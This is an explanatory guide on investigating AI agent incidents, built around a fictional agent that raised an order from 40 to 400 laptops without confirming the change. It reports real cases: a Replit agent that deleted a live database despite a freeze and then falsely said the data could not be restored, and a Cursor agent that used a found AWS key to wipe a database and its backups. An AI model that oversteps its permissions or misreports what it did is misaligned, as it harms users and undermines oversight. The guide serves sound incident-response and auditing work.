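By the time Maria calls, the sales agent's run has ended, but the agent is still serving other customers and could repeat the mistake. Company B can revoke the agent's permission to place orders and still let it answer questions about prices. The company also has to hold the shipment, because that is the only step that can still limit the loss.

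### Preserving records and credentials

Both companies next suspend automatic deletion for the task. NHIMG recommends preserving prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, handoffs to subagents and the log of short-lived credentials issued to the agent. That log is easy to forget, but it shows what an expired token allowed.

The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to judge an incident's severity by what a model could have reached as well as by what it did. If the sales agent's credential also allowed refunds, the company should check the refunds from the same period.

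Enterprises need to save versions of the agent's instructions too, because an engineer who corrects them on the first morning may overwrite the text that caused the error. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) also recommends saving a hash of the agent's configuration, so that investigators can tell whether anyone has changed it since.

The EU AI Act has a related rule for serious incidents with high-risk systems. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Standard Intelligence, a vendor of compliance guidance, concludes that a company should preserve evidence before any rollback unless the system is still causing harm. The rule probably does not cover the laptop order, but the advice suits it well.

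For each file they copy, investigators record who copied it, when, from which system, its hash, and everyone who has held it since. This record is the chain of custody, and NIST's *Incident Response* resource page refers readers to detailed guides on it. The October practices build on NIST's general guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues.

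### The timeline

The investigators search both companies' records for purchase order PO-7731, and Company B's for task-5519. They put the results into one list and note which system wrote each entry:

| Time (UTC) | Record from | Event | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:57:12 | Company A's runtime | Maria asks for laptops | 40 |
| 13:58:05 | Company A's ledger | Finance agent reserves $48,000 | Fits 40 |
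| 14:00:43 | Company A's gateway | Order message leaves | 40 |
| 14:00:41 | Company B's gateway | Order message arrives | 40 |
| 14:01:04 | Inventory tool | Answers a stock check | None |
| 14:01:38 | Company B's runtime | Calls the order tool, which times out | 400 |
| 14:02:09 | Order tool | Receives a second call and creates order 8841 | 400 |
| 14:02:16 | Both gateways | Confirmation goes to Company A | 400 |
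| 14:02:20 | Company A's runtime | Tells Maria the laptops are on order | Not stated |

The message seems to arrive two seconds before it is sent, so at least one clock is wrong. The investigators should leave both original times unchanged in the evidence and order the two entries by what must have happened first.

The quantity was still 40 when the message reached Company B, and it was 400 when the runtime first called the order tool 57 seconds later by Company B's clock. The change therefore happened inside Company B, between those two entries.

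### Linking the actions to authority

For each action that changed something, the investigators look for a credential, a permission and, where a rule requires one, an approval. Goli warns that security teams can often describe what an agent may do but can't prove what it did. An investigation needs to establish both, and the fault often lies in a mismatch between them.

Company A's part is simple to reconstruct. The token in the ledger's log lists Maria as the subject and the purchasing agent as an earlier actor. The agent's $48,000 order was within its $50,000 limit in the register.

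At Company B, the sales agent had a valid permission to create orders, and the gateway allowed the call under rule set 18. The saved copy of that rule set has no rule about quantities. But the call violated version 41 of the agent's instructions, which required it to confirm any change to an order with the customer. Neither company has a record that it asked Maria or her agent.

### The record where 40 became 400

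A wrong order for 400 laptops could have several explanations. The investigators list them all before they read the conversation, because people who already favour one explanation tend to stop looking once they find support for it.

| Explanation | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent asked for 400 | Message at both gateways | Ruled out: both copies contain 40 |
| The order tool counts in boxes of ten | Arguments of the call | Ruled out: 400, unit "each" |
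| The agent ordered 40 ten times | Order database | Ruled out: one order for 400 |
| Another customer's data got mixed in | Model's input | Open |
| Text in a tool's reply misled the model | Model's input | Open |
| The model changed the number with no visible cause | Model's input and output | Open |

The fourth explanation does not require an attacker. Nian and colleagues cite research on agents that serve several users through shared memory and can reapply one user's data to another.

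All three open explanations depend on the model call that ended just before the first order attempt. Its content is in Company B's restricted store, so an independent expert opens it:

```
Task, agent, run    task-5519, sales-agent, run 88
Time                14:01:06 - 14:01:36 UTC
Input: order        PO-7731, LT-14, quantity 40, unit "each"
Input: stock reply  LT-14, 620 in stock, minimum order 400
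Output: tool call   create_order, LT-14, quantity 400, unit "each"
Integrity           matches the root sent to the auditor at 15:00
```

This record shows where the order quantity changed from 40 to 400. The model's input contained the correct quantity and a minimum order of 400, but no other customer's order. The model then wrote a call for 400.

The minimum order is a likely reason for the change, but the record doesn't prove it. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so investigators have to infer the connection. The expert also asks Company B's stock team about the figure and learns that the minimum of 400 is for orders shipped directly from the factory and didn't apply to Company A.

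### Running the model again

The inference can be tested by giving the model the same input again, but a result of 40 this time wouldn't rule out an earlier error by the model. In a post on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft makes the more general point that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Answers can still vary at zero because a provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly change how the numbers round. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks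 higher, and everything after that point may change. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

The agent's environment also changes. The provider may have replaced the model, the stock tool may now return a different number, and the runtime may shorten a long conversation differently. Investigators should therefore supply the saved tool replies instead of calling the live tools, because live calls could also repeat the order for 400 laptops.

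Repeated runs are more informative than a single one. Suppose the expert runs the saved input 100 times and the model outputs 400 in 31 of them. The expert then removes only the words "minimum order 400", and the model outputs 40 in all 100 runs. This is strong evidence that the words contributed to the error, provided the model version and settings are the same as on the day of the order.

Even if the model had written 40 in all 100 runs of the original input, its error rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 orders a week could make about 30 such errors each week.

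Ordinary code is easier to replay than a model. If the incident involved version 3.2 of the order tool, and the expert runs that version in a test system with the same arguments and starting data, it should normally do the same thing every time. A company can therefore replay its tools with some confidence, but should treat replaying a model as an experiment.

### Who answers for the order

A usable finding has the five parts that Nian and colleagues require:

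- **Action:** Company B's sales agent created order 8841 for 400 laptops at 14:02.
- **Context:** The customer had ordered 40. The stock tool returned a minimum that didn't apply, and the first attempt at the order timed out.
- **Compliance:** The agent broke its instruction to confirm changes. No rule at the gateway enforced that instruction.
- **Responsibility:** Company B answers for the change. Within Company B, the agent's owner answers for letting it place orders without a check on quantity, and the stock team for a misleading field.
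- **Integrity:** The two gateways' copies of the message match, and the model call matches a root that the auditor already held.

The record of the model call is the weakest evidence, because Company B's own runtime wrote it. But the record counts against Company B, so the company had little reason to invent it.

Company A shares some of the blame. Its runtime received a confirmation for 400 laptops at 14:02:16 and notified Maria four seconds later that her laptops were on order, without comparing the quantities. An investigation can establish who had the chance to catch the error, but the contract, and perhaps a court, would have to determine whether Company A's lapse reduces what Company B owes.

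### If that record were missing

Company B might not have the content of the model call. Most tracing software leaves it out by default, and Company B could have deleted it after a short retention period.

The timeline would still show that the change happened inside Company B, which is probably enough to decide which company made the error. But the investigators could no longer tell whether the cause was a misleading stock reply, another customer's data, hidden instructions or a fault in the runtime's code, so Company B would have to pay without knowing what to repair.

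If the inventory tool had kept its own copy of the reply, finding "minimum order 400" in it would make one explanation much more plausible. The investigators could then rebuild most of the model's input and run the experiment, but they would have to describe the result as a reconstruction.

With fewer records, less would follow:

| What survives | What the investigators can conclude |
|---|---|
| Everything except the model call | Company B changed the number, for an unknown reason |
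| Company A's copy of the message and the confirmation | Company A recorded 40 going out and 400 coming back, and Company B can dispute the first figure |
| Only the order database | Someone used the sales agent's account to order 400 laptops |

The investigators should also ask why the record is missing. If Company B has the content of every other model call from that afternoon, a gap at 14:01 needs an explanation. If it has never recorded content, the investigators can't infer anything about this order from the gap.

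### Replit's deleted database

Investigations often begin with an agent's description of what it did. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Few of the well-known cases have a public reconstruction based on more than messages from the user and the agent.

In April 2026, a coding agent in the program Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised, as Mallett (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS and writes that the agent found an AWS key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the backups too. Investigators can't confirm that account from the agent's apology, but they could from a log of which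 credential made the deletion call and who had issued it.

The Replit case of July 2025 is more useful because the user tested the agent's claim. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it publicly. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which contained records of more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrote that it had "panicked" and that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway and recovered the data.

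The steps used for the laptop order also apply to Lemkin's case. His freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had credentials for the live database, so the freeze didn't stop it. The messages survived because he saved and published them. A timeline would need the database log showing the command, when it ran and which account ran it, but public reports rely mostly on screenshots. The system allowed the agent to run the command, although Lemkin had clearly prohibited it.

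Testing the agent's explanations matters most. "I panicked" is text that the model produced after the event, and it doesn't identify a cause that an engineer could fix. The agent's claim that the data couldn't be restored was specific enough to check, and it was false. Had Lemkin believed it, he might have given up data that he could recover. Agents can also make a situation look better than it is. *The Agent Has Root*, a security talk about running a small fleet of agents, lists silent failures and false claims among the problems the agents caused.

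Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This assigns responsibility sensibly because it addresses the access that made the deletion possible, regardless of why the model issued the command.

### How well software can find the faulty step

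An investigator with a complete record of quantities can find the change in the laptop order by comparing numbers. Many failures are harder to trace, such as a wrong final answer to a research task on which five agents exchanged forty messages. Researchers call the search for the agent and step at fault "failure attribution", and they usually use an AI model to do it.

The first widely used benchmark was Who&When, from 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with its earliest critical error. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that two agent systems produced the runs using GPT-4o. In the original tests, the best results were 53.5% accuracy for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

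*DeFA* (2026) gives more recent results on the same runs. A simple method in which a model examines the run step by step, tested in three configurations, gave these results:

| What the method had to find | Correct |
|---|---|
| Responsible agent | 41.3% to 46.7% |
| Exact step | 22.3% to 27.2% |
| Within one step | 41.3% to 41.8% |
| Within three steps | 59.2% to 60.9% |

This method is a baseline that more specialised ones try to beat, so its figures show the minimum that 2026 tools can do. The comparison with 2025 is rough because test conditions may differ. Finding the exact step appears to have become easier, but naming the agent hasn't.

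Identifying the agent that caused a failure should be easier than identifying the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act several times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. Even so, the baseline named the wrong agent more than half the time, which makes its results too unreliable to justify disciplining a team or rejecting an invoice.

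The method is better suited to deciding where to read first. The suggested step and the three on either side make up at most seven steps, or 23% of a 30-step run. If the 60% figure holds, the investigator would find the error in those steps in about three cases out of five and have to read further in the rest.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has much more reliable labels because the cause of each failure is known. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that failed as a result. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. But real failures often have several causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds by taking several people's views of the same failure into account.

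In the laptop order, fault depends on which error counts as the earliest critical one. If it is the model's decision to write 400, the sales agent is at fault. If it is the misleading minimum in the stock reply, the fault lies one step earlier, with a tool. Neither answer includes Company A's failure to compare the confirmation with the request. Finding the "earliest error" is therefore useful to engineers who want to fix a run, but it is a poor basis for dividing a bill.

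Investigators also need to know what information a method was given when it was tested. *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution without giving methods the correct final answer, and removes details of the benchmark's construction that reveal where the error is. Some investigators know the correct answer, as with Maria's 40, but real incidents don't come with a hidden label showing where the error is.

### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

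Failure attribution relies on a saved record of the run. When agents' messages end up in a shared document or an email, the names of the agents that wrote each part may be lost. Nian and colleagues describe a method, implicit execution tracing (IET), meant to recover those names from the text itself.

Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how often its model chooses certain tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but an auditor with the keys can measure it. The auditor's program scores successive short stretches of the text against every key and looks for places where the best match changes.

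A simplified example shows why this needs a fair amount of text. Suppose a key marks half of all words as favoured, and the agent picks favoured words 60% of the time instead of 50%. In 400 words, the auditor would expect 240 favoured words instead of 200, which would very rarely happen by chance. In ten words, the auditor would expect six instead of five, which could easily happen by chance. The quantity in a call to an order tool is one or two tokens, so IET could not show which agent wrote "400".

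In tests with four to six agents, IET assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution fell to 21.51% to 24.45%, while other methods reached 0% to 4.17%.

Guessing is the natural comparison:

- Four agents: 1 ÷ 4 = 25%
- Five agents: 1 ÷ 5 = 20%
- Six agents: 1 ÷ 6 = 16.7%

IET's result is therefore slightly worse than guessing among four agents and modestly better than guessing among six. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the other methods scored far below chance, which suggests that a correct answer required more than picking one agent from a list. But an auditor would want IET precisely when names are missing, and a result this close to chance can't support an accusation.

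The company also has to set up IET in advance and control how its models choose tokens, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do. Nian and colleagues write that recovery can't replace good logging, because it can't check rules or repair altered records.

### Auditing tasks that nobody has complained about

Maria noticed her order because it was so large, at 400 laptops. A routine audit looks for errors that nobody has noticed and tests whether the company could reconstruct a task if it had to. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA similarly advises federal bodies to judge a log by whether anyone can use it during an attack.

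An audit of Company B's sales agent might work like this:

1. The auditor gets a list of completed orders from the order database. A list from the agent's own log would leave out any task that the log had missed.
2. After the quarter ends, the auditor picks tasks from the list with random numbers, so that nobody can tidy up particular records beforehand.
3. For each task, the auditor rebuilds the sequence from the records alone, without asking the staff. The result should identify who asked, on what authority, what quantity crossed each handover, who approved it and what changed.
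4. The auditor checks each rule and writes "followed", "broken" or "cannot tell".
5. For a few tasks, the auditor compares the reconstruction with something outside the system, such as a delivery note or the customer's memory.

An answer of "cannot tell" should count as a failure, because otherwise a company could improve its results by recording less. The auditor should also note how long each reconstruction took, since a task that takes two days and the original developer's help to reconstruct is barely auditable.

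Random selection works poorly for rare, expensive tasks. The auditor can examine every order above $50,000 and a random sample of the rest, as long as the two sets of results stay separate.

### What sixty clean tasks prove

Suppose that the auditor examines 60 random tasks and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. To find the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

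- (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05
- 1 − p = 0.05^(1/60) = 0.951
- p = 0.049, or about 5%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean tasks. For the invented company with 20,000 tasks a day, and an hour of work per task:

| Clean tasks | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate | Hours of audit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 974 | 60 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 199 | 300 |
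| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 20 | 3,000 |

An auditor who finds no failures in 60 tasks therefore can't rule out nearly a thousand failures a day. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1% takes about 300 tasks with no failures, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many.

The calculation applies only to the tasks on the list and the period it covers. If Company B changed the agent's model halfway through the quarter, 60 tasks spread over both versions provide less evidence about each version. A sample of the same size supports a stronger conclusion when the agent completed fewer tasks. If an agent completed only 100 tasks all year and an auditor found no failures in a random sample of 60, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than three of the 100 failed.

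Sampling is also a poor way to catch a particular mistake. If one order in 10,000 has the wrong quantity, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none of them. A program that compares the requested and ordered quantities for every task would find them all, if both figures are in the records. The auditor's time is better spent judging what the program can't, such as whether an approval was reasonable, and checking that the program works.

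One failure among the 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%. The auditor should then find the cause and search the full records for similar failures, rather than draw more tasks until the rate looks acceptable. If the agent treated a minimum order as an instruction, Company B can look for every order that equals the product's minimum and exceeds what the customer requested.
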